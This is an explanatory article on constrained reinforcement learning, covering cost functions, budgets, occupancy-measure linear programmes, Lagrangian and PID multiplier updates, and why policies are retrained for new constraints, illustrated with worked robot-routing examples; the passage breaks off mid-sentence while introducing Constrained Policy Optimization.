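# Constrained reinforcement learning with safety cost functions: why policies are usually retrained for each new constraint

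## Reward, cost and budget: how a constrained problem is stated

Constrained reinforcement learning is a family of machine-learning methods for training a system to do a task well while keeping some measured harm under a limit. The task is expressed as a reward, the harm as a cost, and the limit as a budget on the total cost. A delivery robot, for example, might earn reward for reaching its destination and incur cost for every moment it spends in an area reserved for people. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Wachi, Shen and Sui, lists promising applications in robotics, autonomous driving and healthcare, and in tuning language models to be helpful without being harmful.

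The designer usually fixes the reward, the cost and the budget before training starts. Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026) point out in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* that a new constraint therefore means retraining from scratch, even when the reward has not changed. How far that holds depends on which part of the problem has changed, so the reward, cost and budget have to be considered separately.

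### States, actions and policies

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. At each time step the learner (the *agent*) is in a *state* $s$, picks an *action* $a$, receives a *reward* $r(s,a)$ and moves to a new state. The *dynamics* are the probabilities $P(s'|s,a)$ of moving to state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. States, actions, dynamics and reward make up a Markov decision process, or MDP. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

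Girstl and colleagues ran their experiments on a simple case in which a robot moves about a floor plan divided by walls. Its state is its pair of coordinates, and its actions are up, down, left and right. The length of each move varies at random around an average, so the same action from the same spot can end in different places. The robot earns 1 on reaching the goal and loses 0.01 for every step it takes, which favours short routes.

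A *policy* $\pi$ is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. In current work it is usually a neural network. The aim of ordinary reinforcement learning is a policy with the largest expected *discounted return*:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\,r(s_0,a_0)+\gamma\,r(s_1,a_1)+\gamma^2\,r(s_2,a_2)+\cdots\,\big]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, which is at least 0 and less than 1, gives later rewards less weight. At $\gamma=0.99$, the value Girstl and colleagues use, a reward fifty steps away is multiplied by about 0.6. The expectation averages over the randomness in the starting state, the policy's choices and the dynamics.

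The *value function* $V^\pi(s)$ is the same expected return counted from state $s$ onward, and $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ in $s$ and then following the policy. Both depend on the policy, so a doorway near the goal has a high value under a policy that walks through it and a low value under one that turns back. Small problems allow an exact table of values, while in large ones a second neural network, the *critic*, learns to estimate them.

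### Adding a cost and a budget

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is an MDP with one or more cost functions and a budget for each. The robot's cost function charges it 1 for each step inside a hazard zone and 0 everywhere else, and Girstl and colleagues set the budget at 5. With a single cost function $c$ and budget $d$ the problem reads:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\right]\le d$$

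A policy is *feasible* if it stays within every budget, and the solution is the feasible policy with the highest return. A feasible policy may not be useful. For example, a robot that never leaves its starting cell has a cost of zero, provided the cell lies outside the zone. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) defines value functions for cost in the same way as for reward, so a training run typically has both a reward critic and a cost critic.

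Discounting makes the budget a little harder to interpret. A hazard step at time 50 uses up only 0.6 of a unit, so a discounted budget of 5 allows more than five unsafe steps if they come late. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei avoid this in their experiments by adding up undiscounted costs over episodes of fixed length, so their budget limits the average number of unsafe steps per episode.

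Papers in the field take the model from Eitan Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999). Its publisher, Routledge, describes it as a study of a single controller with several objectives, such as low delays and losses and high throughput, and one chapter deals with a single-server queue. Kallenberg's *Derman's book as inspiration* (2013) traces the study of MDPs with additional constraints back to a chapter of Derman's 1970 book on Markovian decision processes. Linear programming finds the best policy exactly for a finite problem with known dynamics. Achiam and colleagues turned to problems too large for that method, where the policy is a neural network and the learner has only samples. Two years later, Ray and colleagues proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard way to state safety requirements for learning agents.

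### A limit instead of a fixed penalty

A designer could instead drop the budget and subtract a fixed penalty from the reward, so that the robot maximises $r-\lambda c$ for some $\lambda$ chosen in advance. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement of a set of simulated test environments, explains the difference with a self-driving car that earns money per trip and pays a fine per collision. If the designer fixes the fine and trips pay well enough, the car may do best by driving recklessly and paying the fines. With a constraint, the designer sets an acceptable collision rate, and training adjusts the fine until the car meets it. This adjustable fine is the Lagrange multiplier, the amount of reward subtracted per unit of cost.

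The robot example shows why the penalty is hard to pick by hand. Suppose the robot has two routes to the goal. The short one takes 30 steps, 12 of them in the hazard zone, and the long one takes 60 steps and avoids the zone. Ignoring discounting, the short route earns $1-0.30=0.70$ and the long one $1-0.60=0.40$. With a penalty of $\lambda$ per hazard step, the short route earns $0.70-12\lambda$, which is more than 0.40 as long as $\lambda$ is below 0.025. The robot therefore spends 12 steps in the zone with a penalty of 0.02 and none with a penalty of 0.03. At exactly 0.025 the two routes tie, and every mixture of them has the same penalised reward, so no penalty reliably produces a robot that averages 5 hazard steps.

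The designer states the budget of 5 directly. The best policy then takes the short route with probability 5/12, for an expected cost of exactly 5 and an expected reward of 0.525. Without the budget, randomising would bring no benefit, because a finite MDP with no constraint always has an optimal policy that never randomises, as Kallenberg notes.

Ray and colleagues point out more generally that no formula converts a desired level of safety into the right penalty before training. If the penalty is too small, the agent behaves unsafely, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. In *Position*, a paper against fixed penalties in deep learning generally, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) needed seven complete training runs to find a workable penalty for a network in which at least half the parameters are zero. A constrained method can train such a network in one run. They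 also note that the effect of a penalty depends on the scale of the other terms in the objective. If all the robot's rewards double, the break-even penalty doubles to 0.05, while a budget of 5 still means five steps.

Penalties can still be appropriate. Ramirez and colleagues accept them where the quantity is a soft preference that the designer is content to trade away. Constraints also still require a good cost function, and an error in it can produce an unsafe agent. Ray and colleagues discuss that criticism and answer it partly by conjecturing that a cost function for "do not physically strike a human" can be reused because it stays relevant whatever the robot is building. This seems right for the cost function, but reusing a policy trained under it needs a separate argument.

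### What kind of limit

The robot that takes the short route five times in twelve is within its budget, but it never has a run that costs 5. Each run costs either 12 or nothing. Whether that is acceptable depends on the kind of limit the designer had in mind, and Wachi and colleagues count seven common formulations. Four of them, or close variants, are enough to place this robot:

| Kind of limit | Requirement on the robot | Does the 5/12 policy meet it? |
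|---|---|---|
| Expected total | Average cost per run at most 5 | Yes, exactly |
| Probability of a bad outcome | Cost above 5 in at most 10% of runs | No, it happens in about 42% |
| Total on every run | Cost at most 5 in every run | No |
| Every step | Never in the zone at any step | No, it breaks the rule 12 times on each short trip |

A paper that refers to a CMDP without further qualification usually means one that limits the expected total cost. For some hazards this is the wrong requirement, because a policy can meet it on average and still fail in individual cases. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023), a survey of methods for limits that hold at every step, gives the example of a robot that may release a glass only over a stable surface. It also discusses collision avoidance in cars.

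A strict enough budget on the expected total cost can stand in for the other kinds of constraint. The probability of entering the zone is never larger than the expected number of steps spent there, so an undiscounted budget of 0.05 guarantees that at least 95% of runs avoid it completely. A budget of 5 guarantees nothing about this probability, because no probability exceeds 1. If costs are never negative, a budget of zero bans violations at every step, because any violation would raise the average above zero. In practice, He, Zhao and Liu report that constrained methods fail to reach zero violations even when the cost limit is zero, which led them to search for better cost functions.

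### Where the cost figures come from

In *online* training, the agent acts in the real world or a simulator and receives a reward and a cost after each action. Safety Gym, for example, returns a separate cost at every time step for each constrained kind of hazard, by default 1 for an unsafe interaction and 0 otherwise, plus a combined cost. The agent needs only the cost function's values at the places it visits, not its formula. These costs come from the policy currently in training, so the average cost of recent runs can be compared directly with the budget. The drawback is that a robot that has to locate the hazard zone from its cost signal must enter the zone to do so. For this reason, Ray and colleagues recommend judging a method by its average cost over all of training as well as by its final policy.

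In *offline* training, the agent never acts in the environment. It learns from a fixed set of steps recorded from another policy or a human operator, each with a state, an action, a reward, a cost and the next state. Wachi and colleagues note that this makes the training itself inherently safe. But the learner must estimate a new policy's cost from records of how others behaved, and if nobody ever took the long route, the records contain little about it. There are also fewer offline methods. For the expected-total constraint, the survey's table of representative algorithms has 18 online entries and 5 offline ones.

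### Three ways a constraint can change

A constraint consists of a cost function and a budget, and this leaves three distinct things that people may mean by "a new constraint".

- **A new budget for the same cost.** The robot may now average only 2 steps in the hazard zone instead of 5. What counts as a hazard step is the same as before, so the old cost records still show whether a given policy meets the new limit.
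- **A new cost function.** The hazard zone moves to another corridor. The budget may still be 5, but it now counts different steps, and the old cost total of a policy need not be any guide to its new one.
- **An added constraint.** The hazard zone and its budget remain, and the robot must also keep its collisions with fragile objects under a second budget. A policy now has to satisfy both.

Girstl and colleagues distinguish changing the budget from changing the cost function when they compare their method with budgeted MDPs. In that earlier approach, the budget can vary without retraining, but the cost function stays fixed. Girstl and colleagues' method is for a changed cost function, and it needs some further training.

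Whether moving a hazard changes the cost function can depend on what the state contains. If a robot's state is only its own position, moving the hazard gives it a new cost function. In Safety Gym, the layout is random in every episode and the robot can perceive the hazards around it. A hazard in a new place is therefore another state under the same cost function, and training has already covered many similar states.

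In all three cases the dynamics stay the same unless stated otherwise. Moving a hazard in Safety Gym leaves the dynamics unchanged, because hazards are circles on the ground that a robot can drive through. Pillars are solid, however, so moving one changes where the robot can go as well as the cost it incurs.

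## How the best policy changes when the constraint changes

None of the three kinds of change alters the dynamics, so the robot can still reach the same places, and only the scores of those places change. This makes it useful to describe a policy by how often it visits each place.

### Counting visits

The *occupancy measure* of a policy $\pi$ is the discounted share of its time that it spends on each state and action:

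$$\rho_\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,P_\pi(s_t=s,\,a_t=a)$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the shares add up to 1. As Szepesvári (2020) shows in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, the expected return is a weighted sum of these shares:

$$J(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a)$$

The expected cost is the same sum with $c$ in place of $r$, so expected reward and expected cost are both linear in $\rho$. If a robot tosses a coin before each run to choose between two policies, its occupancy measure, expected reward and expected cost are each the average of the two policies' values.

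Neither total is linear in the action probabilities. If a robot must turn right at two junctions in a row to reach its goal, and turns right with probability $p$ at each, it arrives with probability $p^2$. The policy halfway between never and always turning right has $p=1/2$, so it arrives a quarter of the time. Averaging the occupancy measures of those two policies instead gives an arrival rate of one half. Dividing each action's share of an occupancy measure by the total for its state recovers the policy: $\pi(a|s)=\rho(s,a)/\sum_{a'}\rho(s,a')$. The policy recovered from the average turns right half the time at the first junction and always at the second.

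Not every set of shares is possible, because a robot has to arrive somewhere before it can spend time there. With $\mu(s)$ for the probability of starting in state $s$, every occupancy measure satisfies

$$\sum_a \rho(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,\mu(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}\rho(s',a')\,P(s|s',a')\quad\text{for every } s$$

and any non-negative numbers that satisfy these equations are the occupancy measure of some policy. Schmalz and Trevizan (2025), in *Solving Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Scalarisation*, compare an undiscounted version to flow through a network, where one unit enters at the start and has to reach a goal.

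Solving a CMDP therefore means maximising a linear function of $\rho$ subject to these equations and one linear inequality per budget. This is a linear programme, which standard software solves exactly. A new budget changes one number, a new cost function changes the coefficients of one inequality, and an extra constraint adds an inequality. The flow equations stay the same in all three cases because they contain only the dynamics and the starting distribution. For a grid of 100 cells with four moves, the programme has 400 unknowns, and a designer who knows the dynamics can solve it again for each new constraint.

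*A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2018) suggests that one main reason CMDPs had not been very popular in reinforcement learning was that this method was hard to extend beyond small, known problems.

### One robot under four constraints

A delivery robot can take three routes from its depot. Route A crosses a lawn, route B crosses a corner of the lawn and passes through a busy courtyard, and route C goes around both.

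| Route | Reward | Steps on grass | Steps near people |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| B | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| C | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The choice of route is the robot's only decision, so the shares $x_A$, $x_B$ and $x_C$ of deliveries by each route describe any policy. Ignoring discounting, a budget of 4 grass steps per delivery gives this programme:

$$\max\ 10x_A+6x_B+3x_C\quad\text{subject to}\quad 8x_A+2x_B\le 4,\quad x_A+x_B+x_C=1,\quad x_A,x_B,x_C\ge 0$$

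The best policy takes A one third of the time and B two thirds, for a reward of 7.33. Solving the programme again for three other constraints gives quite different answers.

| Constraint | Best shares of A, B, C | Reward | Average grass steps | Average steps near people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass at most 4 | 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 7.33 | 4 | 4 |
| Grass at most 1 | 0, 1/2, 1/2 | 4.50 | 1 | 3.5 |
| People at most 2 | 1, 0, 0 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
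| Grass at most 4 and people at most 2 | 3/7, 2/7, 2/7 | 6.86 | 4 | 2 |

Tightening the grass budget from 4 to 1 makes the first policy infeasible. That policy would stay feasible under a looser budget, but another policy would earn more. With a budget of 6, for example, the robot could take A two thirds of the time and earn 8.67.

When the limit applies to steps near people instead of steps on grass, the best policy is to take A every time. The first policy averages 4 steps near people, which is twice the new limit and could not be predicted from its record on grass.

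When both limits apply, no mixture of the two single-constraint policies meets both. The grass policy already reaches the grass limit, so adding any share of the "always A" policy exceeds it, and without that share the robot spends too many steps near people. To meet both limits, the robot needs route C, which neither policy uses.

The robot mixes two routes under one budget and three routes under two budgets. If a linear programme has a solution, it has one with at most as many non-zero unknowns as constraints, not counting the requirement that the unknowns be non-negative. Here the unknowns are the routes' shares, which one constraint makes add up to 1, and each budget adds another constraint. *Reinforcement Learning* (2015), a text on learning algorithms for MDPs, gives a general form of the rule, that with $L$ constraints the best policy randomises in up to $L$ states.

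The best policy can also change while the constraint stays the same. Suppose half of all deliveries now start from a second depot whose only route is paved and empty. Those deliveries use no grass, so the robot can average 8 grass steps on the others, where it should now always take A. Szepesvári gives a two-state example of this dependence on the starting point, and Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023) discuss it in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*. An ordinary finite MDP has a single policy that is best from every start, but a constrained one may not, because the budget links decisions in otherwise unrelated places.

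### What one more unit of budget is worth

To find the best reward for every grass budget at once, plot each route with its grass steps across and its reward up. C is at (0, 3), B at (2, 6) and A at (8, 10). Mixtures of routes fill the triangle between these points, and the best policies lie along its upper edge. With a budget $d$ of up to 2, the robot takes B with probability $d/2$ and otherwise C. From 2 to 8 it takes A with probability $(d-2)/6$ and otherwise B. The best reward is therefore

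$$R(d)=\begin{cases}3+1.5\,d & 0\le d\le 2\\[2pt] 6+\tfrac{2}{3}(d-2) & 2\le d\le 8\\[2pt] 10 & d\ge 8\end{cases}$$

The slope of this curve is the Lagrange multiplier, which here is the reward gained per extra grass step allowed. At a budget of 4 the slope is 2/3, so allowing another half a grass step per delivery adds a third of a unit of reward. At a budget of 1 the slope is 1.5, and beyond 8 it is zero because the grass budget no longer restricts the robot.

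With limits on both grass and people, the multiplier is 19/21 (about 0.90) for grass and 5/21 (about 0.24) for people. The grass budget is still 4, as in the first problem, but the grass multiplier has risen from 0.67 to 0.90 because the limit on people makes route B, which the robot used to save grass, less attractive. So a multiplier learned under one set of constraints can be wrong under another, even for a constraint that did not change.

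The slope never rises as the budget grows. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) prove in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that the best reward is a concave function of the budgets in large and continuous problems too. Their proof relies on mixing the occupancy measures of the best policies for two different budgets in equal parts. The mixture stays within the average of the two budgets and earns the average of the two rewards, so the best policy for the average budget earns at least that much.

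### The right price does not give the right policy

Even if the designer knows the right penalty, 2/3 per grass step, subtracting it from the reward and training an ordinary, unconstrained agent may not produce the best policy for the budget. Routes A and B both score 4.67 and C scores 3, so A, B and every mixture of the two tie for best, as the hazard-zone robot's two leading routes did at a penalty of 0.025. An agent that always takes A is optimal for the penalised reward but averages 8 grass steps, twice the budget. One that always takes B stays within the budget but earns 6 instead of 7.33. The same penalty is right for every budget between 2 and 8, so the penalised reward doesn't specify which of these budgets the agent should meet.

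Szepesvári calls this shortcut "seriously flawed", and both Ding and colleagues and *ReLOAD* (2023), a paper on a training method for CMDPs, call it the *scalarisation fallacy*. A fixed penalty turns the CMDP back into an ordinary MDP, and *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) points out that some policy that never randomises is optimal for an ordinary MDP. A cleverer reward function would not solve this problem in general. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) studies a wider class of problems that includes CMDPs and shows that a single reward function that stays fixed over time cannot express them.

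Szepesvári explains the difficulty with the game of rock, paper, scissors. Against an opponent who picks at random, "always rock" wins as often as any other strategy, but only until the opponent adapts. In a CMDP, the penalty on grass steps plays the part of the opponent. "Always A" is a best reply to a penalty of 2/3, but it exceeds the budget, so the penalty should then rise. Only the mixture of one third A and two thirds B is a best reply that also uses exactly 4 grass steps, so the penalty stays at 2/3.

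A fixed penalty works in some cases. *ReLOAD* notes an exception when a threshold is close to the highest or lowest achievable value, and the delivery robot example has both cases. Any penalty above 1.5 keeps the robot off the grass altogether, and a penalty of zero is right for a budget of 8 or more. A fixed penalty also works for a budget of exactly 2, where any value between 2/3 and 1.5 makes B the only best route.

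If the dynamics are known, an algorithm can also resolve the tie directly. Schmalz and Trevizan search for the right Lagrange multipliers, find all the deterministic policies that tie under them, and calculate the mixture that meets the cost limits. Their method solved 1,264 of 1,290 benchmark planning problems, against 808 for the best earlier methods, which use the linear programme.

### What a zero duality gap promises

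The title of Paternain and colleagues' paper can easily give the impression that prices are enough after all. For a single constraint, their result concerns the quantity

$$g(\lambda)=\max_\pi\ \big[\,J(\pi)-\lambda\,(C(\pi)-d)\,\big]$$

where $C(\pi)$ is the expected cost. No feasible policy can earn more than $g(\lambda)$ at any price $\lambda\ge 0$, because for a feasible policy $C(\pi)-d$ is zero or negative, and subtracting it can only help. With a grass budget of 4, a price of zero gives an upper bound of 10, a price of 1 gives 8, and a price of 2/3 gives 7.33. The *duality gap* is the difference between the lowest such bound and the best reward a feasible policy can earn. In this case it is zero.

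Paternain and colleagues prove that the gap between the best feasible reward and the lowest bound is zero for CMDPs in general, provided that rewards and costs are bounded and some policy stays strictly below every budget. The second condition fails if a budget is zero and its cost is never negative. The theorem is useful because $g$ is convex and has one variable per constraint, so minimising it is much easier than solving the original problem. The theorem also depends on randomisation. If the delivery robot had to stick to one route, its best feasible reward would be 6, but the lowest bound would still be 7.33.

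This matters for neural networks, which cannot represent every policy. The paper's second theorem covers networks that can match any policy's action probabilities to within a total error of $\varepsilon$ in every state, and it bounds the resulting loss by a constant times $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma=0.99$, dividing by $1-\gamma$ multiplies the error by 100. Paternain and colleagues concede that most networks in the literature are less flexible than this, because they output only the mean of a distribution over actions and sometimes its variance. Such a network would struggle to represent a policy that turns sharp left one time in three and sharp right otherwise.

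The theorem shows that the lowest bound equals the best reward, but it does not provide a policy. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) makes the same point about a related problem, noting that duality relates optimal values whether or not any policy attains them. Paternain and colleagues say that their method, which alternates between improving the policy and adjusting the Lagrange multiplier, converges "to the optimal solution". But the theorem behind this claim bounds the value of $g$ after a number of steps, and an agent that always takes A when the multiplier is 2/3 attains that value exactly.

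The experiment does not test the difficulty either. An agent has to cross a river by a short unsafe bridge or a long safe one, and must avoid the unsafe bridge with 99% probability. When the policy was exactly optimal for each penalty, the gap effectively vanished and the agent learned to use the safe bridge. However, a 1% limit is close to the extreme case, in which a high enough fixed penalty also works.

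The theorem also doesn't make $g$ easy to compute. Each evaluation requires solving a complete reinforcement learning problem for a given value of the multiplier, and Paternain and colleagues have to assume that the learning algorithm solves each problem nearly perfectly.

The result also does not automatically extend to other kinds of constraint. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which the designer knows only a range for a transition probability, and the policy must be safe for every value in that range. The duality gap in this example is zero only when the range shrinks to a single value. For a family of risk-averse limits, *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) proves a weaker form of duality under extra conditions, but does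 not settle whether duality holds without them.

### A policy that takes the price as an input

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows that knowing the right constraint weights can tell us little about the best policy. In its example, a robot must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, $R_1$ and $R_2$, and otherwise as much time as possible in a third place, $R_0$. From $R_0$ it can move to either region, and from a region it can stay or return to $R_0$. These requirements are minimums, which are equivalent to budgets with the signs reversed. If the robot chooses between its two options with equal probability at every step, it spends a third of its time in each place, which is optimal.

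Suppose the robot earns 1 for each step in $R_0$ and fixed amounts $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ for each step in the other two regions. If both amounts are below 1, it spends half its time in $R_0$, which leaves too little time for the other two. If one amount is above 1 and larger than the other, the robot moves to that region and never leaves. The right values are exactly 1 for both, but then every policy earns the same, so they don't rule out any policy, even though the right penalty for grass ruled out route C.

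Calvo-Fullana and colleagues give the policy the current weight on each requirement as an extra input alongside the state, instead of searching for a single right weight. They train the policy with ordinary reinforcement learning across many different weights, so that it learns the best behavior for each. While the robot operates, the weights are updated after each block of steps. A requirement's weight rises if the robot has fallen short of it and falls, though never below zero, if the robot has done more than required.

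For the delivery robot, the trained policy would amount to a short table: A when the penalty per grass step is below 2/3, B between 2/3 and 1.5, and C above 1.5. The penalty starts at zero. After each delivery, it rises by 0.1 for every grass step over 4 or falls by 0.1 for every step under 4. The robot takes A for the first two deliveries, which raises the penalty to 0.8. One delivery by B lowers it to 0.6, another by A raises it to 1.0, and two by B bring it back to 0.6. From then on the robot repeats A, B, B, which gives exactly the shares the linear programme found.

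Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that this procedure meets every requirement in the long-run average with probability one, and that the reward falls short of the best by an amount proportional to the step size used to update the Lagrange multipliers (the weights on the requirements). They tested it on a robot that had to monitor four regions for at least 20, 15, 10 and 5% of the time. All 100 runs of 200,000 steps met all four requirements. The robot had no separate reward to maximise, so the test provides little evidence about performance beyond meeting the requirements. *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026) extends the approach to groups of agents, each of which keeps its own copy of the multipliers and compares it with its neighbours' copies.

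The guarantee holds only while the Lagrange multiplier keeps changing. If a designer stops the process and keeps the policy for the current multiplier, the robot will always take A or always take B. Choosing at random among all the policies used so far would also work, but for neural networks this generally means storing all of them, because averaging the networks' weights does not average their behaviour. Ding and colleagues later proved that the final policy can converge if the training method is modified, for instance by adding a small bonus for randomness that breaks the ties.

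The table of best policies for different grass penalties also works for other grass budgets. With a budget of 1, the same updates raise the penalty to about 1.5, and the robot ends up alternating between B and C without any new training. But the table doesn't cover new cost functions. A limit on steps near people, for example, requires the best policies for penalties on those steps, which this robot has never learned.

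## Training with live cost feedback

When the dynamics are unknown, the algorithm has to learn the penalty and the policy together from experience. The usual approach is a *Lagrangian method*, which alternates between improving the policy for the current Lagrange multiplier and adjusting the multiplier according to the cost the agent has just incurred. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this takes only small changes to a standard algorithm's code. A common choice is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which improves a policy in small steps. Adding a multiplier to PPO gives PPO-Lagrangian.

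### One round of training

Training repeats four steps:

1. The agent runs its current policy for some episodes and records the reward and cost of every step.
2. The reward critic learns to predict future reward from these records, and the cost critic learns to predict future cost.
3. The policy changes so as to earn more reward minus $\lambda$ times cost, using the critics' estimates of both.
4. The multiplier $\lambda$ goes up if the episodes cost more than the budget on average, and down if they cost less.

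Step 3 uses the *advantage* of an action, $A(s,a)=Q^\pi(s,a)-V^\pi(s)$, which is how much more reward the action brings than the policy's average from the same state. The cost advantage $A_C(s,a)$ is the same difference for cost. The update makes an action more likely if $A(s,a)-\lambda A_C(s,a)$ is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose the delivery robot takes route A a third of the time and route B the rest of the time, for an average reward of 7.33 and an average of 4 grass steps. Route A then has a reward advantage of 2.67 and a cost advantage of 4. With a multiplier of 0.7, the combined figure is −0.13 for A and +0.07 for B, so the robot shifts towards B. With a multiplier of 2/3, both figures are zero and the robot keeps the same mix of routes.

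Step 4 uses the average measured cost of an episode, $\hat C$, and a step size $\alpha$:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\alpha(\hat C-d)\big)$$

The cost function and the budget enter at different points in the round:

| Step | Cost function | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| Collect episodes | Gives every recorded step its cost | Not used |
| Fit the critics | Supplies the cost critic's training data | Not used |
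| Improve the policy | Enters through the cost advantage | Enters only through the current multiplier |
| Update the multiplier | Enters through the measured episode cost | Enters directly, as $d$ |

Training produces a policy, a reward critic, a cost critic and a multiplier. All four are specific to that run, so they are of limited use for a new constraint. This includes the reward critic, because it predicts the reward of that particular policy.

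### Why the policy keeps alternating

In the delivery example, suppose the grass budget is 4, $\alpha$ is 0.01, and the robot makes one delivery per round, always taking the best route for the current multiplier. Each delivery by route A raises the multiplier by $0.01\times(8-4)=0.04$, and each one by route B lowers it by 0.02.

The multiplier starts at zero. The robot takes A seventeen times in a row, which raises the multiplier to 0.68. This is just above 2/3, so B is now the better route. From then on the multiplier moves between 0.66 and 0.70, and the robot repeats the same cycle of A, B, B as the robot that took the penalty as an input.

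Only the average over a cycle is optimal. The policy saved at the end of training always takes A or always takes B, depending on when training stops.

The first seventeen deliveries also all exceed the budget, by 68 grass steps in total. This follows from the update rule, which makes the multiplier equal to its starting value plus $\alpha$ times the total excess cost so far, as long as it has never been cut off at zero. With a step size of 0.01, the robot has to exceed the budget by about 67 grass steps before the multiplier rises from zero to 2/3. A step size of 0.1 reduces this to about 7, but the multiplier then changes ten times as much with each delivery.

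A neural network does not usually jump from one route to another, and its policy changes gradually. Suppose the robot chooses only between A and B, and takes A with probability $p$. Route A earns 4 more than B and uses 6 more grass steps, and the expected excess over the budget is $6p-2$. With a learning rate $\eta$ for the policy, a simple model of training is

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=\eta\,(4-6\lambda),\qquad \frac{d\lambda}{dt}=\alpha\,(6p-2)$$

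The multiplier rises as long as $p$ is above 1/3, so it peaks when $p$ has fallen to 1/3. By then the multiplier is well above 2/3, so $p$ keeps falling. The multiplier and $p$ therefore circle the optimum without reaching it, and the multiplier lags the cost by a quarter of a cycle.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, found the same quarter-cycle lag when they trained a simulated robot with PPO-Lagrangian. They also note that convergence proofs for Lagrangian methods have relied on updating the multiplier more slowly than the policy, and that these slow updates allow many violations before the penalty takes full effect.

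### PID control of the multiplier

Engineers know this pattern from controllers that respond only to the accumulated error, which they call integral control. A common remedy is PID control, short for proportional, integral and derivative. Stooke and colleagues applied it to the multiplier, with the budget as the target. If $g_k$ is the cost minus the budget in round $k$, the multiplier becomes

$$\lambda_k=\max\Big(0,\ K_I\sum_{j\le k} g_j+K_P\,g_k+K_D\,(g_k-g_{k-1})\Big)$$

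The integral term, with weight $K_I$, performs the ordinary update. The proportional term raises the penalty as soon as the cost exceeds the budget and removes the increase as soon as the cost comes back down. The derivative term responds to a rising cost before the cost reaches the budget, although Stooke and colleagues warn that this term may cause instability.

In the model above, a proportional term adds $-36\,\eta K_P\,(p-1/3)$ to the rate of change of $p$. This acts like friction on a pendulum, so $p$ and the multiplier spiral in towards the optimum instead of circling it.

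Stooke and colleagues' algorithm also divides the penalised objective by $1+\lambda$, so that a large multiplier does not make the policy updates too large. At a multiplier of 2/3, reward has a weight of 0.6 and cost 0.4. *CSPO* (2026), a paper on another constrained method, notes that PID control adds more settings to tune.

The evidence on PID control is mixed. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between PID control and an ordinary Lagrangian method, even after considerable tuning. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) say in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* that good PID settings rarely carry over from one task to another. Their controller estimates and corrects for the disturbances that policy changes and noise cause. It also starts with a target at the policy's current cost and gradually tightens it to the real budget. They report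 up to 74% fewer violations.

Oscillation remains a problem in current work. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as widely recognised even for methods with a single multiplier, and argues that a network with a separate multiplier for every state makes it worse. In *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?*, Cheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the instability to the cost critic, whose poor estimates early in training distort updates to both the policy and the multiplier.

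### Making the last policy the solution

Standard Lagrangian methods can guarantee only that the average over training approaches the optimum. *ReLOAD* aims for the same guarantee for the last policy.

In one experiment, a simulated two-legged robot had to walk while keeping its height below a limit. Under the standard method, the robot switched within a single training run between walking upright, which broke the limit, and lying on the ground, which met the limit but made no progress. Averaging several runs made the learning curve look stable, because the swings happened at different times in different runs.

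ReLOAD changes both updates by using twice the current gradient minus the previous one. For the multiplier this gives

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\alpha(2\hat C_k-\hat C_{k-1}-d)\big)$$

The inner brackets equal $(\hat C_k-d)+(\hat C_k-\hat C_{k-1})$, so the update responds to the latest change in cost as well as to the excess over $d$. This is equivalent to adding a proportional term with weight $\alpha$. The policy update doubles the current estimates of penalised reward and subtracts the previous ones. Because each round visits different states, the agent has to keep a copy of its previous value network and apply both it and the current network to the same data.

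The paper proves that the last policy converges when the method works directly on occupancy measures. It also shows that changing only one of the two updates in this way is not enough in some problems. With the full method, the two-legged robot met the height limit by learning to move forward on its knees.

Across five simulated tasks, ReLOAD finished with a better balance of reward and cost than the standard method, PID control or a fixed multiplier. The researchers chose these tasks because standard agents oscillate on them, so the results show less about ordinary tasks. ReLOAD's convergence proof does not cover neural networks.

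### Limiting each policy update

Instead of waiting for a multiplier to respond to a violation, an algorithm can refuse policy updates that it expects to break the budget. Achiam and colleagues introduced this idea in Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO). Each update looks for the policy with the highest predicted reward that satisfies two conditions:

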